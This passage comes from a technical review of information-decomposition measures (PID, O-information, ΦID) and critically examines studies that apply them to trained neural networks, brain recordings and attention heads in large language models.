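| {F}{C,L}, {C}{F,L}, {L}{F,C} | From one input alone, and also from the other two combined |
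| {F}, {C}, {L} | From one input only |
| {F,C}{F,L}{C,L} | From any two inputs combined, but from none alone |
| {F,C}{F,L}, {F,C}{C,L}, {F,L}{C,L} | From either of two pairs, but not from the third pair |
| {F,C}, {F,L}, {C,L} | From one particular pair only |
| {F,C,L} | From all three combined only |

The third row is the least intuitive. Suppose C and L are independent, F is active when exactly one of them is, and the neuron copies F. The neuron's activity can be predicted from F alone or from C and L together, but not from C or L alone. Any measure without negative atoms assigns the whole bit to {F}{C,L}.

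Schneider and colleagues first rewarded a single atom, {F}{C}, which is the information that the picture and the label share and the other neurons don't yet provide. With this goal, a network with 100 hidden neurons reached 92.8% accuracy on the MNIST digits. They then used a search program to try 1,000 sets of weights for the goal per run and kept those that gave the best accuracy on held-out pictures, raising the result to 94.9%. Although each neuron learns locally, labels and the accuracy of the whole network therefore helped determine its goal.

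Networks with up to 100 hidden neurons matched backpropagation. In larger layers the neurons had trouble settling, and accuracy fell beyond 500 neurons. Limiting each neuron to 100 lateral connections solved this problem, and networks with 2,000 hidden neurons then reached 97.5% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for backpropagation. In another version, the hidden neurons received feedback from the output layer instead of the label. With 100 hidden neurons, this version did worse than the two-input networks, but with larger layers it did better. The output neurons still received the label during training, so all of these networks relied on labels to learn.

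To find out which atoms mattered, Schneider and colleagues set the weights to zero one at a time, and then cumulatively, starting with the least important. Four of them turned out to be crucial on MNIST:

| Atom | Weight | What the weight encourages |
|---|---|---|
| {F}{C} | 0.98 | Encoding relevant information that other neurons lack |
| {F}{L} | −0.99 | Avoiding irrelevant information that other neurons already have |
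| {F}{C}{L} | 0.33 | Some repetition of relevant information |
| {F,C}{F,L} | −0.97 | Avoiding information that requires F together with C or L |

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, a separate search again favoured {F}{C} and {F}{C}{L}, with more emphasis on repetition between neurons. Accuracy was 42.5%, compared with 42.2% for backpropagation and 41.1% with the weights from MNIST. All three are low because the network has only one small hidden layer. The comparison still suggests the best mixture of atoms depends somewhat on the task.

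The accuracy of the atoms is less clear than the performance of the networks. With 20 bins for each input, there are 8,000 possible combinations, and a batch contained only 1,024 pictures. The neuron's formula gives its exact firing probability, which removes part of the usual sampling bias, but estimates for pairs of inputs still rest on a few pictures per combination. Schneider and colleagues found that the networks were similarly accurate with other batch sizes. This shows that the estimates are good enough for training, but they may still be too inaccurate to report as measurements.

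### Measuring neurons that nobody designed

These experiments show that researchers can compute and control the atoms of a single neuron when it has two or three summarised inputs and a two-valued output. The failures are as convincing as the successes, because the duplicated bars and confusable digits produced the expected atoms. But the experiments used the same formula for training and measuring, so they don't show that I_sx describes what neurons do better than other redundancy measures.

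Blümel and colleagues also measured neurons that they had not trained on atoms. In a classical Hopfield network of 500 neurons, they treated the correct pattern element as a second source, although it had no influence on the firing. Redundancy between this element and the input from other neurons stayed high until the network reached its capacity of about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Beyond that, information unique to the other neurons' input gradually replaced it. Blümel and colleagues found the same overall result with four other redundancy measures, and took this as a sign of robustness.

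For the measures without negative atoms, the agreement follows from the PID equations. The input from other neurons completely determines whether a neuron in this network fires, so the pattern element adds no further information about the output. Its unique information and the synergy must therefore both be zero, and the redundancy must equal the mutual information between the output and the pattern element. High redundancy then means that the neurons reproduce the pattern, which is the same as successful recall.

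The same problem arises for most neurons in use today. Without randomness, a neuron's total input determines its output, so any second source can only repeat part of what the total already provides. Backpropagation does not help, because its learning signal is not an input to the neuron's activation, as Schneider and colleagues point out. An infomorphic neuron's inputs are already sorted by purpose, but for an ordinary neuron a researcher would have to split the incoming connections into groups, and the atoms would depend on the split. Synergy between the groups might mean little, since the unit that only added two Gaussian inputs also had synergy. Makkeh and colleagues leave open which information quantities ordinary networks maximise, if any.

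Even a perfect decomposition of this kind would not show what the information is about. If two neurons in the bars experiment exchanged bars, along with all the connections that depend on them, their atoms would change places. A neuron that recognises zeros and one that recognises ones can both have 0.47 bits of redundancy and nothing else. Makkeh and colleagues could tell which neuron had learned which digit or bar because they had assigned the digits and could view the weights as pictures.

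## Groups of neurons measured without a target

Every case so far had a target, which was a class, a stimulus, a token or the unit's own output. Some measures have no target and quantify only how the units in a group depend on one another. They treat all units alike and need only recordings of the units' activity. *Environment-Driven Emergence of Higher-Order Collective Behavior* (2026) uses such a measure because no variable in the systems it covers has a special role.

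### Total correlation, dual total correlation and O-information

Total correlation is the entropy that the units would have if they were independent, minus the entropy they actually have together:

TC = Σ H(Xᵢ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

Dual total correlation starts from the joint entropy and subtracts the uncertainty about each unit that remains once all the others are known. This leaves the information that no unit holds exclusively:

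DTC = H(X₁, …, Xₙ) − Σ H(Xᵢ | all other units).

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, called the difference O-information:

Ω = TC − DTC.

It is positive when redundancy dominates the group and negative when synergy does.

Suppose three units are copies of each other and are active half of the time. Each has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the group, so TC = 3 − 1 = 2. Any unit determines the other two, so DTC = 1 − 0 = 1 and Ω = +1. In an XOR triple, two units are independent and the third is active when exactly one of them is. Each unit again has 1 bit of entropy, but the group has 2, so TC = 3 − 2 = 1. Any two units determine the third, so DTC = 2 − 0 = 2 and Ω = −1.

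| Group | TC | DTC | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one bit | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| XOR triple | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Features A and B with the A-or-B unit | 0.811 | 1 | −0.189 |
| Three copies and an XOR triple side by side | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three separate pairs of copies | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Six independent units | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For three variables, O-information equals redundancy minus synergy, whichever variable is the target. The A-or-B unit therefore has the same 0.189 bits of net synergy as before. For two variables, O-information is always zero. A group of *n* copies has an O-information of *n* − 2, and an XOR group of *n* units has 2 − *n*.

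The calculation takes 2*n* + 1 entropies, so the number of terms grows only linearly with the size of the group, as Gutknecht and colleagues point out. But one of them is the entropy of all the units together, which still takes a lot of data to estimate.

Rosas and colleagues proved that the O-information of independent groups adds up. Three copies of one bit and an independent XOR triple therefore have a total of zero, although both redundancy and synergy are present. Reporting TC and DTC separately doesn't reveal this, because three independent pairs of copies have the same TC and DTC but no dependence among more than two units. The O-information also grows with the number of copies, so ten copies of one bit have a value of +8, enough to outweigh seven XOR triples. A positive value for a whole layer therefore doesn't rule out a lot of synergy.

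### Dividing dependence by group size

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, divide the total correlation into several amounts, none of them negative. Each amount belongs to an order, meaning the size of the groups one has to observe to notice the dependence. They first calculate

C⁽ᵏ⁾ = (*n*/*k*) × (average entropy of all groups of *k* units) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ).

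C⁽¹⁾ is the total correlation, and the decrease from C⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ to C⁽ᵏ⁾ is the part of it at order *k*. The XOR triple has all of its one bit at order three. Three copies of one bit have 1.5 bits at order two and 0.5 bits at order three.

Because the method averages over groups, it can't distinguish the two six-unit systems above, the copies beside an XOR triple and the three pairs of copies. A direct calculation gives 0.6 bits at every order from two to six for both. The method therefore assigns dependence to order six even in the second system, where only pairs are related.

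Calculating the entropy of every group quickly becomes impractical, so Reing and colleagues train neural networks to predict each variable from the others. Each layer combines its summary of the other variables with one more variable and averages the results. The improvement in prediction from one layer to the next estimates the information at the corresponding order. The networks never receive the variable they are predicting, so they cannot memorise and copy it as an autoencoder can.

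Reing and colleagues tested the method on error-correcting codes, in which small groups of variables are independent and look exactly like noise. One code has seven variables with seven possible values each, and any three are independent. Guessing leaves 19.7 bits of uncertainty, summed over the variables. Two types of autoencoder did no better, while the new method reduced the uncertainty to 2.4 bits. For pure noise, no method beat guessing on new data. On a harder code with 11 variables, of which any five are independent, the new method left 20.9 of 38.1 bits.

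The method was less successful at identifying the order. In a test with five variables, the fifth indicated whether an odd number of the other four were active. The method should have found 1 bit at order five, but it found 0.93 bits at order four and 0.59 at order five. The total is too high, and most of it is at too low an order. Reing and colleagues attribute the detection at order four to the averaging step.

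The researchers also analysed recordings of 160 cells from a salamander's retina, with about 300,000 samples. Their method predicted the cells' activity better than the autoencoders and the other models they tried. Most cells were easy to predict with any method, and a few caused most of the errors. Only the new method could predict some of these few. The researchers take this as a sign that higher-order dependence is confined to certain neighbouring cells, but they acknowledge that their networks may just be better at learning the functions involved.

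The paper proposes the method for both biological and artificial networks, but leaves a full test on trained artificial networks to future work. Ehrlich and colleagues later tried a version that uses a target on their digit classifier, as described above.

### Estimating O-information

Sampling bias can make independent units look synergistic, as it does in PID. Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, derived an approximate correction. For three independent units with *K* bins each and *N* samples, it implies that the average estimate is about

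−(*K* − 1)³ / (2*N* ln 2).

With ten bins and 1,000 samples, this is −0.53 bits, the same false net synergy as in the earlier PID example. With 50 bins and 10,000 samples, simulations by Gehlen and colleagues gave an average of −3.11, although the true value is zero and the lowest possible value is −5.64. The correction removes only part of the bias: with ten bins and 1,684 samples, it changed the average estimate from −0.377 to −0.142. They therefore recommend comparing results with simulated independent variables. XOR triples are biased in the opposite direction, so they look less synergistic than they are.

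Two of the studies of trained networks below avoid binning by using a Gaussian copula. This method replaces each unit's activities with values from a bell curve, keeping their rank order, and calculates all the entropies from the correlations between pairs of units. It can therefore miss the kind of dependence that O-information is meant to detect.

Suppose two units have independent Gaussian activities. A third unit's activity is positive if the first two have the same sign and negative otherwise, and its magnitude is random. The true O-information is −1 bit, but the estimate is zero because no two units are correlated. The earlier group, in which one unit only added two Gaussian inputs, has an O-information of −0.21 bits. A negative estimate from this method is therefore not evidence of an XOR-like interaction.

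### Neuron groups that matter for classification

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, trained 20 networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer, they searched for the groups with the lowest and highest O-information. They tried every group of up to six neurons and built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time. Every group also included the digit label, so the analysis still depended on labels even though it had no designated target.

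Clauw and colleagues found that redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy dominated the last. They suggest that early neurons share general features, such as edges, while later neurons specialise in particular classes. Gutknecht and colleagues had found higher redundancy in the deeper layers of a similar classifier. Both results could be right, because Clauw and colleagues report the most extreme of thousands of groups, whereas Gutknecht and colleagues report averages for a whole layer.

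Adding the label to the group also doesn't ensure that the result concerns the label. If three neurons copy each other but carry no information about the digit, the group still has an O-information of +1 after the label is added.

To test whether the synergistic groups mattered, Clauw and colleagues reset these neurons to their initial weights and retrained them with the other neurons frozen. Accuracy dropped less than when they did the same with randomly chosen neurons or with the neurons that had the highest individual mutual information with the digit, and those two sets performed about equally well.

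This is good evidence for choosing neurons as a group, but it doesn't show that synergy is the reason it works. The neurons that are most informative individually may all carry the same information, and a search for low O-information tends to avoid such duplicates. A fairer comparison would select informative neurons one at a time and skip those that add nothing new.

### Changes during grokking

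Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, studied it in small networks that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. (Other researchers have followed grokking with an entropy-based count of features, discussed in the section on sparse autoencoders.)

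The hidden layer had 250 neurons, too many to search directly. Clauw and colleagues sorted them into ten clusters of neurons with similar activity and treated each cluster as one variable. They could then examine all 1,013 groups of two or more clusters. They took the highest O-information as the network's redundancy, and the lowest, with its sign reversed, as its synergy.

With a weak penalty on large weights, they identified five phases:

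1. Redundancy is high and synergy is low.
2. Synergy rises quickly while redundancy falls, and the error on new examples peaks.
3. Both decrease.
4. Both increase rapidly.
5. Synergy falls, redundancy rises, and accuracy on new examples improves.

With a penalty 20 times as strong, the third and fourth phases disappeared and the network generalised sooner. Even stronger penalties prevented grokking, and synergy stayed lower. The researchers suggest that an early peak in synergy may predict grokking, but say confirming this requires more models and statistical tests.

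Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic part of a network with all other neurons set to zero. With the stronger penalty, it generalised in fewer passes through the data than the original network. However, they acknowledge that the remaining neurons did not perform much worse when trained on their own. The experiment therefore provides little support for their view that synergistic interactions cause grokking.

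The calculation uses no labels, which makes this the clearest example of measuring a trained network without a target. The researchers do use labels to interpret the phases, because they need the correct answers to know when the network generalises. If a hundred neurons carry nearly the same signal, clustering merges them into one variable, so the measurement can't detect the redundancy among them.

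In *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025) used tensor networks, a type of model borrowed from quantum physics, to sort data into three classes. They measured only the model's outputs, computing the O-information of the three class scores, which the model learns to match to the labels.

When a model was trained on small pictures of dresses, sneakers and bags, O-information began negative and jumped to a positive value after eight or nine epochs, as accuracy improved. With satellite data on three types of farmland, O-information stayed negative and the model performed poorly on new data. Pomarico and colleagues interpret positive O-information as a sign of successful learning.

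A simple calculation casts doubt on this. If three classes are equally common and a perfect classifier gives the correct class a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, any two scores determine the third, and the O-information over the pictures is −0.415 bits. If a classifier could only separate the pictures into two equally large groups, and each of its three scores took a different value for each group, any one score would determine the other two, and the O-information would be +1 bit. The model in the study recognised about 90% of new sneakers but fewer than 10% of new bags, so its positive O-information may partly reflect a failure to learn the bag class.

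### Spike trains

*Quantifying dynamical high-order interdependencies from the O-information* (Stramaglia, Scagliarini and colleagues, 2020) analysed 169 channels of neural activity from a monkey judging which way dots were moving. Earlier work had divided the neurons into those that carry information about the monkey's decision before the signal to respond, those that carry it only afterwards, and those that never do.

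The O-information of each of the two informative sets rose about 400 milliseconds after the signal. The O-information of the uninformative set did not respond to the signal. The measurement used no labels, but the division into sets depended on the monkey's decisions.

The researchers then used an informative neuron's next activity as the target and searched for the groups of neurons that influenced it most synergistically. Supposedly uninformative neurons often belonged to these groups, especially the larger ones. Neurons that carry no information about the decision on their own may therefore still affect neurons that do.

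### From the group to a single unit

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) objects that O-information doesn't reveal whether a *specific* feature interacts redundantly or synergistically. One can partly answer this by removing a unit and measuring the change. Scagliarini, Nuzzi and colleagues (2022), in *Gradients of O-information*, define the score of unit *i* as

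∂ᵢΩ = Ω(all units) − Ω(all units except *i*).

A unit with a positive score adds mainly redundancy, and one with a negative score adds mainly synergy. The scores distinguish the six-unit examples, which have the same total of zero. In the example with three copies and an XOR triple, each copy scores +1 and each member of the triple scores −1. In the example with three pairs of copies, every unit scores 0. Applying the same subtraction twice gives a score for a pair of units. Scagliarini and colleagues demonstrated the scores on a physical model of interacting spins and on US economic indicators, not on neural networks.

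With on/off units, adding one unit can raise O-information by at most 1 bit but can lower it by as much as *n* − 2 bits, where *n* includes the new unit. For example, five independent units have an O-information of zero, and adding a sixth that records whether an odd number of them are active lowers it to −4. All six units have a score of −4, because removing any one of them leaves five independent units, so the score can't be used to identify the unit that combines the others. Similarly, dog, car and the A-or-B unit each score −0.189, although only the A-or-B unit mixes anything.

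The scores also don't depend on what the units respond to. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) notes that O-information, like mutual information, stays the same under any invertible transformation of individual variables, such as swapping firing and silence. Three copies of a dog detector have an O-information of +1, and so do three copies of a car detector if cars are as common as dogs. A researcher can use the scores to decide which units to study together, but still has to compare the units' activity with something outside the group to learn what they encode.

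## Brain regions and attention heads, with their own future as target

For any group of units, the group's own activity at the next moment can serve as a target that needs no labels. Researchers can then study what information the units carry forward and whether they carry it separately or jointly. Neuroscientists first did this with regions of the human brain, and in January 2026 a group of researchers applied the same method to the attention heads of language models.

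### From four atoms to sixteen

Suppose we record two units at one moment and again at the next. Their present states are the sources, and their joint next state is the target. An ordinary PID divides the information that the sources carry about the target into four atoms. The atoms show where the information comes from, but not which unit holds it afterwards.

Mediano, Rosas and Carhart-Harris (2019), in *Beyond integrated information*, therefore proposed integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which classifies the information twice, by how the units hold it now and by how they hold it next. Four possibilities at each moment give sixteen atoms. For example, Syn→Un¹ is information that is now available only from both units together and will next be available from unit 1 alone. The published version of the framework, *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information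 Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2025), groups the atoms into six modes:

| Mode | Atoms | What happens to the information |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Red→Red, Un¹→Un¹, Un²→Un², Syn→Syn | The same unit or units keep it |
| Copy | Un¹→Red, Un²→Red | One unit has it, then both do |
| Transfer | Un¹→Un², Un²→Un¹ | It moves from one unit to the other |
| Erasure | Red→Un¹, Red→Un² | Both units have it, then only one does |
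| Downward causation | Syn→Un¹, Syn→Un², Syn→Red | A joint property determines what single units do |
| Upward causation | Un¹→Syn, Un²→Syn, Red→Syn | Single units determine a joint property |

Three systems of two on/off units show why the distinctions are useful. In the first, unit 2 copies the previous state of unit 1, and unit 1 is random. In the second, unit 1 is on if exactly one unit was on before, and unit 2 is random. In the third, both units are random, except that the number of units that are on stays odd if it was odd and even if it was even.

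An older index takes the information the pair of units carries about its joint future and subtracts the information each unit carries about its own future. It gives 1 bit for all three systems. ΦID assigns that bit to transfer (Un¹→Un²) in the first system, to Syn→Un¹ in the second and to Syn→Syn in the third. In the third system, neither unit alone gives any information about the future, but the two together determine whether an odd number of units will be active at the next step.

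The studies of brains and language models use only two of the sixteen atoms. Persistent synergy is Syn→Syn, and persistent redundancy is Red→Red.

Calculating the atoms takes sixteen equations. Nine come from ordinary mutual information, because one can observe unit 1, unit 2 or both at each of the two moments. Six more come from an ordinary redundancy measure, applied forwards and backwards in time. In *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021) showed that the only other quantity needed is the information that both units share now and both will share next. They defined it in two ways, one based on Ince's measure and one on MMI. The 2025 version uses MMI, which defines this quantity as the smallest of the four mutual informations between one unit now and one unit next.

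### A map of the human brain

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*, used brain scans to decompose the interactions between brain regions into redundancy and synergy. Redundancy was mostly associated with sensory and motor processing, and occurred among regions that have direct anatomical connections and form separate modules. Synergy was highest in networks associated with complex thought, including the executive control network and the default mode network, which is active when people are not attending to an outside task. Human brains showed more synergy than those of other primates.

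The comparisons with anatomy and with other species matter because they do not come from the decomposition. *Competitive interactions shape brain dynamics and computation across species* later added another, reporting that synergy also decreases when drugs cause a loss of consciousness. The map therefore seems to reflect something real about the brain. Whether it reflects the *combining* of information depends on the redundancy measure. Neuroskeptic (2020) reports in *The "Synergistic Core" of the Human Brain?* that the study's preprint used MMI.

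### Attention heads in place of brain regions

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, repeated the procedure with attention heads. Here a moment is the generation of one token. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers 60 prompts, ten of each of six types: correcting grammar, tagging parts of speech, simple arithmetic, common sense, abstract and creative thinking, and social situations.
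2. It generates 100 tokens for each prompt. At every token, the researchers record the norm of each head's output, which is the length of the vector and thus a single number.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculate persistent synergy and persistent redundancy and average both over the prompts.
4. They average each head's scores over all its partners, rank the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtract the second rank from the first.

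In a model with 100 heads, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy, counting from the lowest, has a score of 90 − 20 = 70.

Scores were highest in the middle layers and low in the early and late layers. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a synergistic core and the rest a redundant periphery. They found this pattern in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, and also in DeepSeek V2 Lite, where they measured expert modules instead of heads. They then examined copies of Pythia-1B saved during training and found that the pattern was absent from the earliest copies and developed gradually. The architecture did not change during training, so it cannot explain the pattern by itself.

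They also treated the scores for pairs as the strengths of links in a network. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning shorter paths connect its members, while the redundancy network had higher modularity, meaning it divides more clearly into groups. Luppi and colleagues had found the same difference in the brain. The researchers suggest that the first layers assemble tokens into larger units, the middle layers combine information from different sources, and the last layers turn the result back into tokens.

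These results show where the high scores are, but not that language models have a lot of synergy or that one model has more than another. The scores are based on ranks, which are relative, so the scores of all heads in a model always add up to zero. Unless the two rankings agree exactly, some heads will score above zero even if every head has more redundancy than synergy in bits. The curves that compare models also run from 0 to 1 by construction.

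A pair of heads is also the largest group that the method examines, so it misses any synergy that requires three or more heads.

Recording only the norm discards the direction of a head's output, which probably carries most of its content. A head could write one vector after a singular noun and the opposite vector after a plural noun. The two vectors have the same length, so the recorded activity would never change. The head's persistent synergy and persistent redundancy with every other head would then be zero, although it distinguishes singular from plural perfectly. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also note that they did not measure neurons in the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a model's parameters and may store much of its factual knowledge. Token detectors and positional neurons are all in those layers.

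### Damaging and training the heads

To test whether high-scoring heads matter, the researchers switched heads off one after another, either from highest score to lowest or in random order. After each step, they measured how much the model's next-token probabilities had changed. They fed both the damaged and the intact model the text the intact one had written, so early differences could not accumulate. In all four models tested, switching off the high-scoring heads first changed the probabilities more than the random orders did.

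In a second test, they added random noise to the weights of some heads and gave the models competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the top 25% of heads, less when it was in randomly chosen heads, and least when it was in the most redundant heads.

In the third test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further while updating only half of its heads: the more synergistic half, the more redundant half or a random half. They used both supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. They ran each version five times.

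| Training | Synergistic half against random half | Synergistic half against redundant half |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Higher accuracy, effect size about 1.4 | Higher accuracy, effect size about 5.0 |
| Supervised | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The effect size is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between runs. A value of 5.0 means that the two sets of runs did not come close to overlapping, but the gain in accuracy could still be small if the runs hardly varied. The value of 1.4 is rather uncertain because there were only five runs on each side, and its 95% interval is roughly 0 to 2.8. The researchers reported each reinforcement-learning run's best result out of six checkpoints on the MATH benchmark itself, which makes all three versions look somewhat better than they are.

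Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast by arguing that supervised training encourages a model to memorise, which any head can do, whereas reinforcement learning encourages it to generalise, which requires synergy. But a difference in data could also explain the contrast. The supervised runs used OpenMathInstruct-2, while the reinforcement-learning runs used the training problems of MATH, whose test problems were then used to measure the result. Separating the two explanations would require using the same problems for both kinds of training.

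Depth is a more serious alternative explanation. The high-scoring heads are mostly in the middle layers, so damaging or training them mostly affects the middle of the network, while the random heads came from any layer. Choosing random heads from the same layers, as Dravid and colleagues did with their matched neurons, would show whether a head's score tells us anything beyond its layer. Without this control, the experiments are good evidence that the selected heads matter but weak evidence that synergy is the reason.

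### Two units that have nothing to do with each other

Two units that never interact provide a simple test of whether persistent synergy measures what its name suggests. Each unit carries *a* bits about its own next value and none about the other's. Intuitively, each unit stores its own information, so Un¹→Un¹ and Un²→Un² should both be *a*, and the other fourteen atoms should be zero.

ΦID begins with a cumulative term for each of the sixteen combinations, which counts the information available in that way or in any less demanding way. Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026), in *DIPHINE*, give the general formula under MMI. One lists the ways of observing the units now and the ways of observing them next, and takes the smallest mutual information between any item on the first list and any item on the second. For the two unrelated units, the terms are:

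| Observed now ↓, observed next → | Either unit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* |
| Unit 1 | 0 | *a* | 0 | *a* |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | *a* | *a* |
| Both together | *a* | *a* | *a* | 2*a* |

The top right and bottom left corners cause the problem. As in the two-bit copy, MMI counts separate information of equal size as shared. In ΦID this happens twice, once forwards and once backwards in time.

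Each atom is its cumulative term minus all the atoms below it. For synergy, this amounts to taking "either unit" minus "unit 1" minus "unit 2" plus "both together", first along each row and then down the column of results:

- Either unit: 0 − 0 − 0 + *a* = *a*
- Unit 1: 0 − *a* − 0 + *a* = 0
- Unit 2: 0 − 0 − *a* + *a* = 0
- Both together: *a* − *a* − *a* + 2*a* = *a*

Persistent synergy = *a* − 0 − 0 + *a* = 2*a*.

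Persistent redundancy is the top left term, which is 0. The full set of atoms is:

| Now ↓, next → | Red | Un¹ | Un² | Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 0 | 0 | *a* |
| Un¹ | 0 | *a* | 0 | −*a* |
| Un² | 0 | 0 | *a* | −*a* |
| Syn | *a* | −*a* | −*a* | 2*a* |

These values satisfy the definition of ΦID. They add up to 2*a*, which is all the information the pair carries about its future, and adding each atom to those below it gives every cumulative term. Four of the atoms are negative, and Galeano Muñoz and colleagues mention that, in general, atoms can be negative under MMI.

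Persistent synergy therefore equals all of the information, even though the units have never influenced each other. If each unit keeps one bit, the pair has 2 bits of persistent synergy, compared with 1 bit for the parity-preserving system used to illustrate it in the original papers. If the units carry different amounts of information, persistent synergy is twice the smaller amount. For two independent Gaussian units, where each unit's successive values have a correlation of 0.8, *a* is 0.737 bits and persistent synergy is 1.47 bits.

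Using Bertschinger's measure for ordinary redundancy would make the two corner terms zero. The only atoms left would be Un¹→Un¹ and Un²→Un², each equal to *a*, as expected.

This is a property of the formula, so a high score for persistent synergy cannot by itself establish that two heads combine information. In a network of completely unrelated heads, every redundancy score would be zero, and the synergy ranking would order the heads by how well each one's norm predicts its own next value. The heads in these models are very probably related.

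The other findings do not rule this out. If training makes the norms of middle-layer heads more predictable from one token to the next, the synergistic core would appear during training, as it did in Pythia-1B. The network of links could also look the same, because even unrelated heads have a strong link when both are predictable. These links would join all the predictable heads into one dense group without separate modules.

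One could test how much of the synergy pattern comes from predictability by pairing a head's norms on one prompt with another head's norms on a different prompt. Each series would remain as predictable as before, but the heads could no longer interact. If middle-layer heads still had the highest synergy, most of the pattern would come from predictability. The same test would work for brain regions if the two regions' recordings came from different people.

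### Which redundancy measure the study used

The derivation applies to the study of attention heads only if that study used MMI, and the paper is unclear about which measure it used. Its methods section gives the formula for I_min, Williams and Beer's original measure. But the researchers calculated the atoms with Mediano and colleagues' published software, and the 2021 preprint describes versions of ΦID only for Ince's measure and MMI. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, also state that the study used MMI, and Rosas co-authored both papers. It is therefore much more likely that the study used MMI.

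I_min would not have avoided the problem. Suppose each of two unrelated units is on half the time and is equally likely to stay in either state. I_min then gives the same corner terms as MMI, and persistent synergy is again 2*a*.

Riedl and Rosas come closest to a published response in their own guidelines, where they warn that MMI can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. They also advise researchers to test their software on examples with known answers, including one with only unique information, on which they note that MMI and Bertschinger's measure give different results. For the kind of analysis used on attention heads, they recommend adding a null model, a comparison with data in which the interaction is absent. Following these recommendations would reveal that ΦID turns unrelated storage into persistent synergy, although neither mentions this problem.

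Galeano Muñoz and colleagues applied ΦID with MMI to the heartbeat and breathing of healthy volunteers. The largest atoms were each signal's own storage and persistent synergy, which are also the largest in the table for unrelated units. Heartbeat and breathing do influence each other, so the formula is probably not the whole explanation, but it could account for much of the synergy.

They also proved that persistent synergy is the hardest of the sixteen atoms to estimate. Errors in four or six of the nine mutual informations affect its estimate, while errors in only one affect the estimate of persistent redundancy. A ranking by synergy is therefore likely to be noisier than a ranking by redundancy.

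### Should claims of emergence rest on PID?

Drawing a broader conclusion from this line of work, Riedl and Rosas argue that nobody can compare or refute claims of emergence without a common criterion. Researchers often call a capability emergent, or a system more than the sum of its parts, but they may mean that attention heads interact, that a group of AI agents does better than its best member, or that a person and an AI solve a problem neither could solve alone. Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

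This has a clear advantage over calling an ability emergent because it appears suddenly in larger models, since the suddenness can depend on how the answers are scored. It also distinguishes parts that contribute jointly from redundant ones. Proca and colleagues had already linked synergy to combining inputs in small networks, and Riedl and Rosas present the attention-head study as evidence at a larger scale. They accept that simpler measures are often more practical, but they think PID is still useful for explaining what those measures capture, even when it can't be computed.

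Their argument is strongest when neither source alone carries information about the outcome, because any information the two provide together must then be synergy under every measure without negative atoms. They discuss an experiment in which people working with an AI improved on questions that neither could answer alone. It is hard to establish that neither had any information, though, because an AI that always gets a question wrong may still offer a useful hint.

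Most cases are less clear, and whether they meet the criterion depends on the redundancy measure. Riedl and Rosas admit that the theory does not determine which measure, parts, target or time interval to use. One of their tests for emergence is whether two units have any synergy about their joint future. The two unrelated units pass this test under MMI, which gives them *a* bits of synergy, but fail under Bertschinger's measure, which gives them none.

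Another of their tests does not need a redundancy measure. It takes some summary *V* of the whole system and calculates

Ψ = I(*V* now; *V* next) − Σ I(unit *k* now; *V* next).

If *V* is the joint state of the two unrelated units, Ψ = 2*a* − *a* − *a* = 0, which is correct. In the system that preserves whether the number of active units is odd, if *V* records that property, Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. But Ψ subtracts shared information once for every unit that has it, so it can be negative even when there is synergy, which makes a positive value more informative than a negative one.

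Riedl had used both tests in an experiment with groups of ten AI agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target, with "too high" or "too low" as the only feedback. Both tests indicated emergence. Riedl controlled for the tendency of each series to resemble its own past, which is the kind of control needed for the unrelated units. The analysis also compared two redundancy measures, MMI and I_min, but both make the same mistake about the two-bit copy. In their guidelines, Riedl and Rosas ask for a second measure from a different family that could give a different result from the first, and this pair hardly meets that standard.

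Riedl and Rosas also use PID to make predictions, including one about grokking, the delayed generalisation that Clauw and colleagues studied. They expect redundancy to dominate while a network memorises and synergy to take over abruptly when it begins to generalise, and they cite that study as partial support. In that study's final phase, however, synergy fell while accuracy on new examples improved. The prediction may still be right, because Clauw and colleagues used the O-information rather than PID. A proper test would have to specify the redundancy measure in advance, because otherwise a failed prediction could always be blamed on the choice of measure.

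## Counting the features in a layer with sparse autoencoders

To count the features in a layer, researchers have to analyse the layer's activity as a whole, which sparse autoencoders let them do without labels. Scores for single neurons and PID atoms for pairs of neurons do not measure superposition, because both depend on how the layer's features line up with its neurons.

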